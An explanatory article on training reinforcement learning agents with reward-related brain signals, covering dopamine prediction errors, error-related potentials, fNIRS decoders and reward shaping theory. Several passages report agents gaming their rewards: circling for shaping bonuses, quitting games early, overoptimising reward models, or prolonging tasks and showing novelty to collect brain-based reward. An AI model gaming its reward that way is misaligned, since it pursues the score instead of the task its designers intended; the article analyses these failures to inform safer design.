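# Using reward-related brain signals to regularise reinforcement learning agents and to design reward functions

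## Reinforcement learning and reward in the brain

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to maximise a number called reward. Someone has to choose how that number is calculated, and a poor choice leads to bad behaviour. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) cites programs that kept collecting intermediate rewards without reaching the goal, and others that left a game early to avoid losing points. Humans and other animals also learn from reward, and neuroscientists have found brain activity that varies with how good an event is, or with how far it exceeds expectation. Researchers in a small field are trying to use that activity to train artificial agents. Some record people's brain or bodily responses and use them as the agent's reward. Others use brain recordings to constrain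 what the agent learns, try to infer what the brain treats as reward, or write reward functions modelled on drives such as hunger.

### Agents, policies and values

In reinforcement learning, the agent is the program that learns, and the environment is everything it acts on. At each step, the agent takes an action, and the environment moves from its current state to a new one and returns a reward. The reward function is the rule that assigns this reward, and the policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (Jensen, 2023) illustrates these terms with a small grid that has a cliff along one side. The agent receives a reward of −100 for walking off the cliff, +50 for reaching the goal, and −1 for every other step. Because each extra step lowers the total reward, the best policy is to take the shortest route to the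 goal that avoids the cliff.

The agent tries to maximise its total reward over time, not just the next reward. Most algorithms give later rewards less weight by multiplying them by a discount factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1 for each step of delay. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that is three steps away counts as 7.29. The value function V(s) gives the total discounted reward that the agent can expect from state s onwards, which depends on the agent's policy. In Jensen's grid, squares beside the cliff have low value for an agent that moves at random, even when they are close to the goal, because such an agent often falls. The same squares have high value for an agent that follows the best policy.

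At first the agent does not know these values and has to estimate them. It can do so without waiting for the end of the task, because good estimates must agree with each other: the value of one state should equal the reward received on leaving it plus the discounted value of the next. The amount by which they disagree is the reward prediction error, δ (delta):

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward just received, s is the state the agent has left and s′ is the state it has entered. If the agent's value estimates are 5 for s and 8 for s′, the reward is 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, then δ = 1 + 7.2 − 5 = 3.2. The outcome was better than expected, so the agent raises its estimate for s by a fraction of the error, set by the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate rises from 5 to 5.32. If the estimate for s′ had been only 2, the error would have been 1 + 1.8 − 5 =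 −2.2 and the estimate for s would have fallen. Once the estimates are right, the errors average zero and learning stops. Over many repetitions of this procedure, called temporal difference learning, the error moves backwards in time from the reward to the earlier states that predict it.

### Adding to the reward

An agent learns slowly when reward comes only at the end of a long task. Reward shaping adds an extra term F to the task reward R to guide the agent along the way. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes the agent as training on R + F while its designers judge it on R alone. The agent may learn to collect F instead of doing the task. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for driving towards a goal but did not penalise it for driving away, and it rode in circles around its starting point,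 with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

Klassen's lecture *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), on the 1999 paper that dealt with this problem, reduces the bicycle example to a short row of states. Each move gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. If each move towards the goal also gives a bonus of 3, a step forward gives a net reward of 2 and a step back gives −1, so the agent gains 1 each time it steps forward and back. Without discounting, it can repeat this forever and collect more reward than by going to the goal.

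The paper itself, by Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, shows which extra rewards avoid the trap. The designer gives every state a number Φ(s), its potential, and pays the agent the difference in potential between the state it enters and the state it leaves:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

If the potential rises by 3 with each state along Klassen's row, the reward for a move forward is still 2, but for a move back it is now −4. The trip there and back loses 2, as it did without the bonus. In general, the agent loses on leaving a state whatever bonus it gained on entering it, so the total bonus over an episode depends only on the potentials of the first and last states. The agent cannot change the first, and the designer must set the last to zero. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains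 that otherwise it would bias the total and could change the best policy. Klassen proves the same result for individual actions by showing that shaping lowers the long-run value of every action available in state s by Φ(s), so it cannot change which action is best there.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that an extra reward of any other form may lead to a worse policy unless one assumes more about the task. They suggested potentials based on distance to the goal or on subgoals reached, and reported in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that these can cut learning time substantially.

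A device that uses brain signals to score each of an agent's steps as good or bad works like Klassen's bonus of 3, and the theorem does not rule out the agent pursuing the score for its own sake. The classic guarantee also assumes a potential that stays fixed during training, whereas a person's reactions may shift as the agent improves. Later theorists extended the result to potentials that change over time, though Bahrpeyma finds little theory on how changing signals interact with the neural networks and stored experience of current systems. Even a signal that meets the conditions cannot correct a mistaken task reward, because it leaves the best policy unchanged. For human reactions to change what the agent ends up doing, and not only how fast it learns, they have to change the objective.

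### Learning the reward from people

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) derives rewards from people's judgements. People score the agent's behaviour or say which of two examples they prefer, engineers fit a network called a reward model to predict those judgements, and the agent trains on the reward model's output. Kaufmann and colleagues list as one benefit that the agent can practise on behaviour nobody has labelled. Since the reward model is only an approximation, an agent that pushes its score very high may find behaviour that the model overrates. Developers of language models therefore commonly subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, usually the model as it stood before this stage of training. The agent then maximises the reward model's average score minus β × KL(π ‖ π_ref), where π is the policy being trained, π_ref is the reference and β sets the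 strength of the penalty. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the outputs that the policy produces, where π/π_ref is the probability the policy gives an output divided by the probability the reference gives it. It is zero when the two policies agree everywhere and grows as the trained policy comes to favour outputs that the reference made improbable.

The Kullback-Leibler term is a regulariser, a term in the training objective that limits which solutions training will choose but does not state the task. A simpler regulariser penalises large weights in a network, which discourages the network from fitting chance patterns in its data. Designers must set the strength of every regulariser. At zero it has no effect, and at a very high setting the agent satisfies the regulariser and neglects the task. Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroAI for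 AI Safety*, a survey of ways neuroscience might make AI safer, warn that when designers combine several aims in one objective, one often dominates. A brain-based regulariser typically penalises mismatch between the agent's internal activity and activity recorded from a brain. Using one does not require anyone to interpret the recorded activity as a sign of approval.

### The brain's reward system

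Dopamine is a chemical messenger. The dopamine neurons most closely linked to reward learning are in two small regions of the midbrain, the ventral tegmental area and the substantia nigra. Their fibres run to the frontal cortex and to the striatum, deep in the forebrain. The lower part of the striatum, the ventral striatum, includes the nucleus accumbens. By the 1990s, several lines of evidence tied these neurons to reward. Amphetamine and cocaine prolong dopamine's effects. Rats will press a bar for electrical stimulation of the pathway and often prefer it to food or sex. Animals given dopamine blockers learn more slowly to work for food.

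Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, interpreted recordings from single dopamine neurons in monkeys. In one task, a monkey received a drop of fruit juice for touching a lever when a small light came on. Before training, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice. After several days of training, the burst followed the light instead of the juice. When the monkey made a mistake and received no juice, firing fell below its resting rate at the moment the juice would have come, more than a second after the light.

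Temporal difference learning predicts this pattern. Let the juice be worth 1 and leave out discounting:

| Event | r | V(s) | V(s′) | δ | Observed firing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juice arrives, before learning | 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 | Burst |
| Light comes on, after learning | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 | Burst |
| Expected juice arrives | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | No change |
| Expected juice fails to arrive | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | Dip |

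The dopamine response varies in size as well as direction. Schultz's later review, *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk* (2010), describes firing that scales with the difference between the reward received and the reward expected, though this is less visible when the reward is smaller than expected, because a neuron's firing rate cannot fall below zero.

Many laboratories have since replicated the core finding across tasks, species and recording methods. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, also describe a causal test by Steinberg and colleagues that used an effect called blocking. A rat that already knows that one cue predicts food learns nothing about a second cue presented alongside it, because the food is no surprise. When the experimenters used light to activate the rats' dopamine neurons, the artificial burst of dopamine substituted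 for the missing surprise, and the rats learned about the second cue.

The match between dopamine activity and the reward prediction error δ has limits. Only 55 to 80% of the dopamine neurons in the monkey experiments behaved this way, and Dudhabhate and Costa place the clearest examples in the pathway from the ventral tegmental area to the ventral striatum. The burst was much the same for apple and for juice, so it reflects the amount of reward but not the type. Schultz and colleagues pointed out that an animal learning from this signal alone might approach food when it was thirsty. The neurons mostly did not respond to unpleasant events such as a puff of air. Some researchers now hold that dopamine also tracks errors about things other than reward, such as movement. Even on the classic account, the signal is δ, not the reward r, so an agent that received it as reward would get nothing for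 a success that the brain had fully expected.

In people, most of the evidence comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen that follow brain activity. Activity in the ventral striatum and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, tends to rise with how much a person values what is on offer. Researchers call this a valuation signal. The review *Mapping the Neural Basis of Neuroeconomics with Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging* (2024) describes an experiment by Chib and colleagues in which activity in one ventromedial area tracked people's willingness to pay for money, trinkets and snacks alike. Such a common scale would be useful for training agents, which need one number for very different outcomes. The link between activity and value is familiar enough that another fMRI study, *Neural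 Representation of Valenced and Generic Probability and Uncertainty* (2024), tested for it first to check that its data were sound, and found it. But in *Ventral Caudate and Anterior Insula Recruitment During Value Estimation* (2020), a study of cues that arouse passionate feeling, the ventromedial response was about the same at all four levels of value that participants reported.

### Four uses, and a test for them

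Engineers can bring this system into an agent's training in four ways. First, they can read a reward from a person who watches the agent: a sensor records the person's response, and software converts the recording into the r of the equations above. *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (Donoso, 2026) proposes a version of this for large AI models, called "reinforcement learning from human brain". Second, they can use recordings as a regulariser. Nobody has to watch the agent during training, because the recordings can be made beforehand, from people looking at pictures or listening to stories. Third, they can treat the brain as a learner with an unknown reward function and try to infer that function from its behaviour and activity. This extends inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from behaviour. Fourth, they can write a reward function by hand, modelled on a biological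 drive, which relies on a theory of the brain and needs no recordings.

Brain recordings are expensive, and people can already press buttons, rank options and explain themselves. Mineault and colleagues therefore argue that brain data is worth collecting on a large scale only if it provides more information for the money than behaviour does, or information that behaviour cannot reveal.

Overt behaviour is usually a more practical source of information than brain recordings. Mineault and colleagues cite estimates that speech conveys about 39 bits per second and that many other kinds of overt behaviour convey at most 10. They compare these with the best rates reported for reading information out of human brains. Electrodes implanted in the cortex reached 13.33 bits per second for speech and 6.56 for handwriting. Decoding text from fMRI reached 6.95, but scanning requires a special room and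 technicians. Free spelling by electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity from the scalp, reached 1.31. Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS), a portable method that shines light through the skull to measure blood oxygen, reached 0.078, or one yes-or-no answer about every 13 seconds. EEG reached 16.86 when people picked letters by looking at flickering targets, but Mineault and colleagues consider that technique less relevant to training AI, and a person who can choose a target by looking could press a key instead. None of these figures measures how fast a device can read a person's opinion of what an agent has just done, since most describe deliberate communication or the decoding of pictures and movements.

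The remaining possibility is that brain signals provide information that people cannot or will not give. Mineault and colleagues suggest moral judgement, the automatic reactions of a driver who avoids an accident, and states such as intent or malice that may not match what a person does. Donoso argues more generally that all voluntary action originates in brain activity, so brain activity must contain at least as much information as action does, and recordings may capture some of the surplus. It is hard to dispute that brain activity contains at least as much information as action, but this does not establish that recordings capture the surplus, which depends on the instrument, the software and the quantity of interest. Settling the question requires training one agent on brain signals and another on the same people's ratings or button presses, then comparing the two.

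## Turning brain activity into a number an agent can use

A sensor on a person's head produces a stream of voltages or light readings, but an agent needs a single number for each action. A decoder is software that converts a short stretch of the recording into that number, such as an estimated 70% chance that the person has just noticed a mistake. The quality of the estimate depends first on which parts of the brain the sensor can pick up.

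### What each sensor can reach

EEG electrodes detect the combined voltage of many nerve cells that are active together. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (Poole and Lee, 2021), a tutorial on training agents with biological signals, describes EEG as safe, portable and fairly cheap. EEG tracks changes in brain activity within milliseconds but locates them poorly.

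EEG mostly records the cortex, the brain's outer layer. The ventral striatum, where fMRI studies find a valuation signal, lies much deeper. *From surface to depth* (Herzog, Vähäsarja and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why the striatum's activity hardly reaches the scalp. Unlike cortical cells, striatal cells do not line up at right angles to the skull, so their voltages add up poorly. The remaining signal weakens as it passes through other regions and mixes with their signals.

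An fMRI scanner can measure activity in the ventral striatum, but it is expensive and fixed in place, and the blood-oxygen response lags the brain activity by about six seconds. Herzog and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to estimate the striatum's fMRI signal from EEG, using simultaneous recordings of 19 men playing a gambling game. The estimates correlated with the real signal at 0.32 on average, compared with 0.21 for a simpler linear model. A correlation of 0.32 accounts for about a tenth of the variation in the signal. For each test, the researchers held back one run of the game and trained on all the others, including runs by the same man, so the result does not show how well the network would work on a new person. The estimated signal was higher after wins than after losses, but the difference was statistically significant at the usual level only on a one-sided test.

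An fNIRS sensor on the forehead picks up activity in the prefrontal cortex just behind it. *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (Santaniello, Russell and colleagues, 2025) uses fNIRS because it tolerates movement better than EEG and locates activity more precisely. fNIRS cannot reach the striatum either, and its signal lags behind brain activity by 5 to 7 seconds.

Electrodes inside the skull avoid most of the blurring, but they require surgery and cover only the places where surgeons put them. Wilson, Sarma and colleagues (2019), in *Cortical Topography of Error-Related High-Frequency Potentials During Erroneous Control*, used them in three participants to map activity at 70 to 100 cycles per second linked to errors in a cursor task. *Closed-loop error damping in human BCI using pre-error motor cortex activity* describes a decoder that classifies each 80-millisecond window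 of firing rates from motor cortex cells as good or bad control of a cursor. Both experiments concern people's own control of a device, not their opinion of an independent agent.

| Method | What it reaches | Delay | Noise | Cost and convenience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | Mostly the cortex, poorly localised | Milliseconds | Eye movements, muscles, unrelated brain activity | Fairly cheap and portable |
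| fNIRS | Cortex near the surface | 5 to 7 seconds | Movement, blood flow in the scalp | Portable |
| fMRI | Whole brain, including the striatum | About 6 seconds | Head movement | Expensive, confined to a scanner |
| Implanted electrodes | Tissue next to the electrodes | Milliseconds | Lower than at the scalp | Requires surgery |

A scalp device therefore cannot directly record the dopamine system described in the previous section. Researchers who use one must instead find a response in the cortex that varies with how well the agent is doing.

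### The brain's response to errors

The most popular candidate signal is the error-related potential (ErrP), a brief change in the EEG after a person makes or notices a mistake. A single response is hard to see among the brain's other activity, so researchers reveal its shape by averaging the EEG over many errors and subtracting the average over correct trials.

When people make an error in a task that demands fast responses, the voltage over the front and centre of the scalp dips about 50 to 200 milliseconds later. A positive wave often follows at 200 to 500 milliseconds, further back on the head, and seems to depend on whether the person is aware of the error. When people learn of a mistake from feedback, the dip comes roughly 250 milliseconds after the feedback. Recordings and brain scans suggest that the early dips arise mainly in the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of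 the frontal lobes.

For training agents, the most relevant case is a person who watches someone or something else make the mistake. Xavier Fidêncio, Klaes and Iossifidis (2022), in *Error-Related Potentials in Reinforcement Learning-Based Brain-Machine Interfaces*, collected the timings from earlier experiments, some of which appear here:

| Situation | People | Peaks, in milliseconds after the event |
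|---|---|---|
| Making an error in a fast-response task | 91 | Negative 80, positive 200–500 |
| Receiving feedback on one's own performance | 18 | Negative 230–330 |
| Seeing a cursor disobey one's command | 5 | Positive 200, negative 250, positive 320, negative 450 |
| Seeing another person's error | 18 | Negative 252 |
| Watching a cursor that moves by itself | 6 | Positive 200, negative 260, positive 330 |
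| Watching a robot | 2 | Positive 300, negative 400 |

Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues looked for a characteristic waveform for each kind of error and did not find one, because peaks and timings differed even between similar tasks. A decoder built for one task may therefore check for the response at the wrong time in another. Chavarriaga, Sobolewski and Millán (2014) report in *Errare machinale est*, their review of a decade of work on ErrPs, that the response is also weaker in people who only watch a device than in people who control it, which is a disadvantage when people passively supervise an agent.

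Chavarriaga and colleagues conclude that the rarity of errors affects the ErrP but cannot explain it alone. Most experiments include few errors, but researchers found similar, though smaller, responses when 40% or 50% of the machine's actions were wrong. Chavarriaga and colleagues also cite evidence that the response appears when an outcome differs from what the person expected. On that account, the ErrP resembles the reward prediction error δ more than the reward r, and a person who has come to expect the machine to fail may react less when it does.

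### From recording to reward

To decode EEG, engineers first filter out slow drifts and fast muscle activity by keeping a middle band of frequencies. They then cut the recording into windows, reduce each window to a list of numbers called features, and give the features to a classifier trained on examples with known answers. In the studies that Chavarriaga and colleagues reviewed, researchers typically removed frequencies above 10 or 20 cycles per second, used a few electrodes over the front and centre of the head, and took the part of the signal between 200 and 600 milliseconds after each event. Accuracy was often 70 to 80%. Chavarriaga and colleagues had the impression that different classifiers performed about equally well, and suspected that any differences came largely from the people recorded, since most studies were small.

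Kim (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, a master's thesis, carries the process through to a reward. Kim used a public dataset of EEG from 12 people who had watched a robot do unexpected things. The recordings came from 32 electrodes at 1,000 readings per second. Kim reduced them to 256 per second, kept frequencies between 1 and 20 cycles per second, and cut out two-second windows. Each window therefore contains 32 × 512 = 16,384 numbers. A small neural network converts these into p, the probability that the window contains an ErrP, and the reward is

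r = 1 − p

The agent receives a reward of one minus the network's estimated probability of an ErrP, so an 80% chance gives 0.2. Kim multiplies this reward by a weight and combines it with rewards for finishing the task and penalties for collisions.

A simpler rule gives the agent −1 whenever p exceeds a threshold. It treats a probability of 55% like one of 95%, so the agent learns as much from a doubtful detection as from a clear one. Kim's rule preserves the difference, but its reward is never negative, so an agent that can prolong a task may get more reward by doing so than by finishing.

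The classifier learns whatever separates its two sets of examples, which may have nothing to do with judging errors. If the wrong moves in an experiment always go to the left, the watcher's eyes follow them, and the classifier can identify the wrong moves from the electrical signal the eyes produce. Chavarriaga and colleagues report that eye movements have had little influence in the studies that checked, but they recommend balancing the directions of movement and testing for this influence in each experiment.

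### Which action does a response belong to?

Most ErrP experiments avoid the problem of timing by having the device make one distinct move, wait about two seconds or more, and then make another. Because the time of each move is known, the software can examine the EEG just after it. This limits the agent to slow, separate steps.

When a robot arm moves continuously, the decoder has no set moments at which to look for an error response, because an observer may notice a mistake at any time. *Online asynchronous decoding of error-related potentials during the continuous control* (Lopes-Dias, Sburlea and Müller-Putz, 2019) tested whether a decoder could find the response without being told when to look. Fifteen people steered a robot arm towards a target with their hand movements. In 30% of trials, the arm suddenly stopped and rose by 5 centimetres. Every 18 milliseconds, the decoder examined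 the latest 450-millisecond window of EEG. It reported an error when its output for two windows in a row exceeded a threshold chosen for that person. If it did so after the arm had stopped, the person regained control.

The decoder caught the error in 70% of the faulty trials and raised a false alarm in 13.2% of the normal ones. Normal trials lasted only about two seconds, so this rate means about four false alarms per minute of faultless movement. These participants were also controlling the arm, which produces stronger responses than watching. *Error-Related Negativity-Based Robot-Assisted Stroke Rehabilitation System* reports a lower detection rate, with a decoder missing about 64% of the error responses against ongoing background EEG.

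Blood-flow signals make the problem worse. An agent that acts ten times a second takes 50 to 70 more actions before the fNIRS response to a given action becomes clear. The decoder's output might then reflect a response to any of these actions, or to several at once. The designer can spread the blame over every action in that period, but most of them may have been harmless. Faster electronics would not shorten the delay, because it comes from how slowly the blood vessels respond.

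### The Tufts experiment with fNIRS

Santaniello and colleagues, at Tufts University, built a public dataset for studying whether fNIRS can show how well an agent is doing. They recruited 25 people aged 19 to 27 and excluded two from the analysis. Participants wore a sensor on the forehead and sat in front of a screen. The three tasks were placing a cube on a target with a simulated robot arm, landing a spacecraft between two flags (Lunar Lander), and flying a bird through gaps between pipes (Flappy Bird). Each task had a passive version, in which people watched an agent, and an active version, in which they steered it with a keyboard or game controller. Each person completed three or four of the six combinations of task and version, lasting two to five minutes each, which gave at least 10 people per combination.

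In the passive tasks, the experimenters made the agents fail on purpose. An agent began with a near-optimal policy and, with some probability, switched to bad actions for the rest of the episode. *Mapping Neural Signals to Agent Performance* (Santaniello, Sassaroli and colleagues, 2025), the first report on this work, gives that probability as about 0.3. In the two games, the program moved the probability of the policy's best action to the least likely one. For example, probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for three actions would become 0, 0.2 and 0.8. The robot either moved smoothly to the wrong place, which counted as suboptimal, or jerked about and dropped or threw the cube, which counted as worst-case.

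The researchers filtered the fNIRS signals and cut them into windows, mostly 5 to 7 seconds long to allow for the delay in blood flow. They calculated six statistics, such as the mean and slope, for each of eight signals, giving 48 numbers per window. They then labelled each window by the agent's performance at the end of the window. Much of the blood-flow response in a window reflects events from several seconds earlier. The labels work in the passive tasks partly because a failing agent kept failing, so a label could fit those earlier events too. The method would have difficulty with a single bad action in an otherwise good run.

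Santaniello and colleagues measured success with the F1 score. For a class such as "failing", the score combines the share of the decoder's detections that are correct with the share of real cases the decoder finds, and it is low if either share is low. Decoders trained and tested on the same group of people averaged 67% when distinguishing good performance from bad, where chance is 50%, and 46% when distinguishing optimal, suboptimal and worst-case performance, where chance is 33%. Watching and steering gave similar results, although participants described watching the two games as "boring".

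The scores fell when the researchers tested a decoder on someone whose data it had not seen. They then calibrated it by training it further on a fifth of that person's data. Averaging the paper's results over its six combinations of task and role gives these F1 scores:

| | Same group | New person | New person, after calibration | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two classes | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
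| Three classes | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.33 |

Santaniello and colleagues report that calibration raised scores by 17% for two classes and 41% for three, though the averages in the table imply a gain of about 13% for two classes. These are relative gains on scores that began at or below chance. A calibrated two-class decoder scored only 0.05 above chance.

The team also trained models to estimate how far each action departed from the choices of 10 near-optimal policies. These models explained about 80% of the variation within the original group, but they failed almost completely on new people. In the most successful case, steering the spacecraft, calibration with 30% of the person's data raised the variation explained from 1% to 23%.

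Differences between people's brains probably account for much of this drop, but overlapping data may also have inflated the scores within the group. A new window began every one or two seconds, so neighbouring windows shared most of their data. If one went into the training set and its neighbour into the test set, the decoder could score well because it had trained on a near-copy of the test window.

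ErrP decoders seem to transfer better. Kim trained on 11 people, tested on the twelfth, and repeated this for each person, reporting accuracies of 70 to 90% for most. *Intrinsic interactive reinforcement learning* describes a decoder that learned from people watching a simulated robot and then worked while they interacted with it. Its accuracy averaged 91% when errors and correct actions counted equally, with individual scores from 84 to 99%. With a real robot, the average was 90%, but scores varied more, from 73 to 98%. Calibration still takes time because each person has to see enough errors. *Towards unlocking motor control in spinal cord injured* used 22 errors per participant and chose each person's time window by looking at the average response.

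### From classifying performance to training a robot

The Tufts study classifies an agent's performance but does not train one. A follow-up, *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* (Santaniello, Brower and colleagues, 2026), used the robot recordings from 21 people to train a simulated arm without anyone watching it. The researchers added the recorded states and actions to the arm's training and used the decoder's output on the matching brain data to adjust what it learned. A comparison arm received the same recorded states and actions without the adjustment.

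The researchers tried the signal in three places. They added it to the reward, used it to decide which experiences the robot should study most, or used it to alter the Q-value, which is the total future reward expected from taking a certain action in a certain state. The adjustment was

new value = (old value + c × μ) × β

where c is the decoder's confidence, μ is the typical value for the class it predicted, and β sets the overall strength. Suppose the old Q-value is 4 and typical Q-values are 5 for good actions and 2 for bad ones. With a confidence of 0.7 and β at 1, the Q-value rises to 7.5 if the decoder classifies the action as good and to 5.4 if it classifies it as bad.

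Altering Q-values clearly sped up learning, choosing experiences helped a little, and adding to the reward made almost no difference. The benefit came early in training, and data inserted after the robot's success rate had passed about 20% gave none. Deliberately corrupting the decoder's output shrank the gains, so the robot was using information in that output.

It is less clear that the information had to come from a brain. The decoder was trained to predict labels from near-optimal policies, so the experimenters already had a more accurate version of its signal. They also trained it on all the available participants, and if the training data included the replayed windows, its output would partly reflect memorised labels. Santaniello and colleagues acknowledge that the labels may not match what the watcher thought, and that using four-second windows avoids the question of which action caused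 a response. They leave a comparison with other kinds of human feedback to future work, so the study does not show whether brain signals are more useful than button presses.

### How often a detected error is real

A decoder's accuracy can give a misleading idea of how far to trust its alarms. Suppose that 10% of an agent's actions are wrong and that the decoder is right 75% of the time, both for wrong actions and for correct ones. Out of 1,000 actions, 100 are wrong and the decoder flags 75 of them. The other 900 are correct, but it flags a quarter of those too, which is 225. It has raised 300 flags, and only 75 of them, or one in four, mark a real error. In general,

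share of flags that are real = (e × h) / (e × h + (1 − e) × f)

where e is the share of actions that are wrong, h is the share of wrong actions that the decoder flags, and f is the share of correct actions that it flags.

Many experiments hide this effect because they include so many wrong actions. Santaniello and colleagues discarded data from the more common class to make the classes about equal in size. With equal classes, three-quarters of the flags in the example would be real. As the agent learns, it makes fewer mistakes, so the flags become less reliable. Once 2% of actions are wrong, only about one flag in 17 marks a real error. Overall accuracy can also mislead, since a decoder that never reports an error would be 98% accurate at that point.

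False alarms do more damage when a robot reacts to each flag than when an agent learns from many. A robot that undoes its last move at every flag would, in the example, cancel three good moves for every bad one. A learning agent can average the flags. A correct action draws a flag 25% of the time and a wrong one 75%, so if a person watches the same action 20 times, the expected number of flags is 5 if the action is correct and 15 if it is wrong. A correct action would draw 10 or more flags in only about one in 70 such series. Chavarriaga and colleagues note that reinforcement learning can still reach the best policy with noisy rewards, provided the decoder performs better than chance.

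Averaging takes many repetitions, though, and a person has to watch them all. It also works only if the decoder's mistakes are random. If a correct but surprising move regularly produces an ErrP, more repetitions will strengthen the agent's tendency to avoid it.

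## What reward signals in the brain say about human values

Even a perfect decoder would be of little use if the activity it decodes were a poor guide to what people value. The argument for using brain reward as a guide has four premises:

1. The recorded activity is a reward signal.
2. The signal tracks what the person wants.
3. What the person wants at that moment is what they would endorse on reflection.
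4. Signals from different people are comparable, so designers can combine them.

Using one person's brain signals as an agent's reward requires the first two. Serving that person's considered judgement also requires the third, and serving many people requires the fourth. Using brain signals to regularise an agent requires none of them.

### Inferring reward from activity

Neuroscientists linked the ventral striatum to reward by giving people rewards and measuring which brain regions became active. Decoding reward from a scan requires the opposite inference, from activity to reward. The psychologist Russell Poldrack argued in 2006 that this step, known as reverse inference, is weak whenever a region is also active for other reasons. His example was Broca's area, a part of the frontal lobe involved in language. He estimated from a database of published scans that activity there would raise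 the probability that a person is using language from 50% to only 69%, because many other tasks also activate it.

The reward system also responds to things that are not rewards. *Dopamine signaling in the nucleus accumbens core mediates latent inhibition* (Kutlu, Zachry et al., 2022) found that new but neutral cues trigger dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens of mice, and that the response fades to baseline with repetition. *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* (Costa, Shimbo et al., 2025) found that dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens of rats varied with their errors as they learned to predict cues with no value. fMRI adds further ambiguity because it measures blood oxygen, not dopamine. An agent that earned reward whenever its user's ventral striatum became active might learn to show the user new things, whether or not the user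 liked them.

*Dopamine, Prediction Error and Beyond* (Diederen and Fletcher, 2020) reviews theories in which dopamine carries an unsigned prediction error, which is the same size for a pleasant surprise and an equally great disappointment. An agent could learn from such a signal that an outcome was unexpected, but not whether to repeat the action that caused it. The ErrP, which is recorded at the scalp, causes the same difficulty because it is sensitive to surprise.

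### The dispute over dopamine

Researchers can measure dopamine directly in animals, but they still disagree about what it represents. On the standard account, an animal predicts what will follow a cue, and dopamine represents the reward prediction error. In *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022) proposed an alternative called ANCCR (adjusted net contingency for causal relations, pronounced "anchor"). Under ANCCR, the animal learns by looking back. After something important happens, such as a reward, it searches its memory for events that preceded the reward more often than chance would explain. Dopamine, on this account, marks the events whose causes are worth learning.

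The two accounts make the same predictions for most of the classic experiments. Jeong and colleagues therefore designed eleven tests on which they differ, and measured dopamine in the nucleus accumbens of mice. These are four of them:

| Situation | Prediction error account | ANCCR | Observed dopamine response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained mice get sugar water at random times | Response to sugar falls slightly with experience | Rises | Rose in every mouse |
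| The wait since the last sugar was long | Response to sugar is smaller | Larger | Larger |
| The delay from cue to reward grows from 3 to 9 seconds | Response to the cue falls | Little or no change | No significant change |
| Rewards stop following the cue | Response to the cue disappears as the mice stop expecting sugar | Stays positive | Stayed positive |

The Transmitter's *Does a new theory of dopamine replace the classic model?*, a reply by a dopamine researcher, argues that these tests covered only simple versions of temporal difference learning and that modified versions can explain some of the same data. The researcher's group had used virtual reality to move mice suddenly closer to or further from a reward. Dopamine briefly rose after a jump forward and fell after a jump back, as expected from the difference between V(s′) and V(s) in the prediction error. Jeong's team claimed that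 ANCCR reproduces this result, but the researcher's group found that the output of the team's code did not match the recordings.

Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, gave mice extra rewards besides those that followed a familiar cue. When the extra rewards came without warning, the mice licked less and released less dopamine in response to the familiar cue. When another cue preceded the extra rewards, neither response changed. Qian and colleagues consider these results incompatible with ANCCR. A commentary, *What dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025), agrees that the results support the prediction error account, provided the error is calculated from what the animal believes is happening. If the same holds for people, two users who want the same thing equally could produce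 different signals because they understood the situation differently.

Supporters of ANCCR have replied. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* suggests that mice may treat two cues for the same reward as interchangeable. If so, every cued reward still followed a familiar kind of cue, which would have protected the original association. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* reports that the amount mice learn from each pairing of cue and reward is proportional to the time between rewards. If rewards come half as often, the mouse learns twice as much from each one, so the total learned in an hour stays the same. In standard models, more pairings in the same time produce more learning.

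Part of the disagreement may come from treating dopamine as a single signal. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, trained mice to turn left or right depending on the pitch of a sound, and recorded dopamine in two parts of the striatum. In the ventral striatum, dopamine behaved like a reward prediction error. In the tail, at the rear of the striatum, it rose when the mouse moved and did not change significantly when the reward was larger or smaller than expected. The tail response shrank as the mice learned which way they would turn after each sound, and grew again when white noise replaced a familiar sound. Greenstreet and colleagues call this an action prediction error, the difference between the action an animal takes and the action its habits predict. Stimulating dopamine release in the tail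 made the mice more likely to repeat the choice they had just made for that sound, regardless of the choice's value, so a dopamine reading from this region would be useless as a measure of value.

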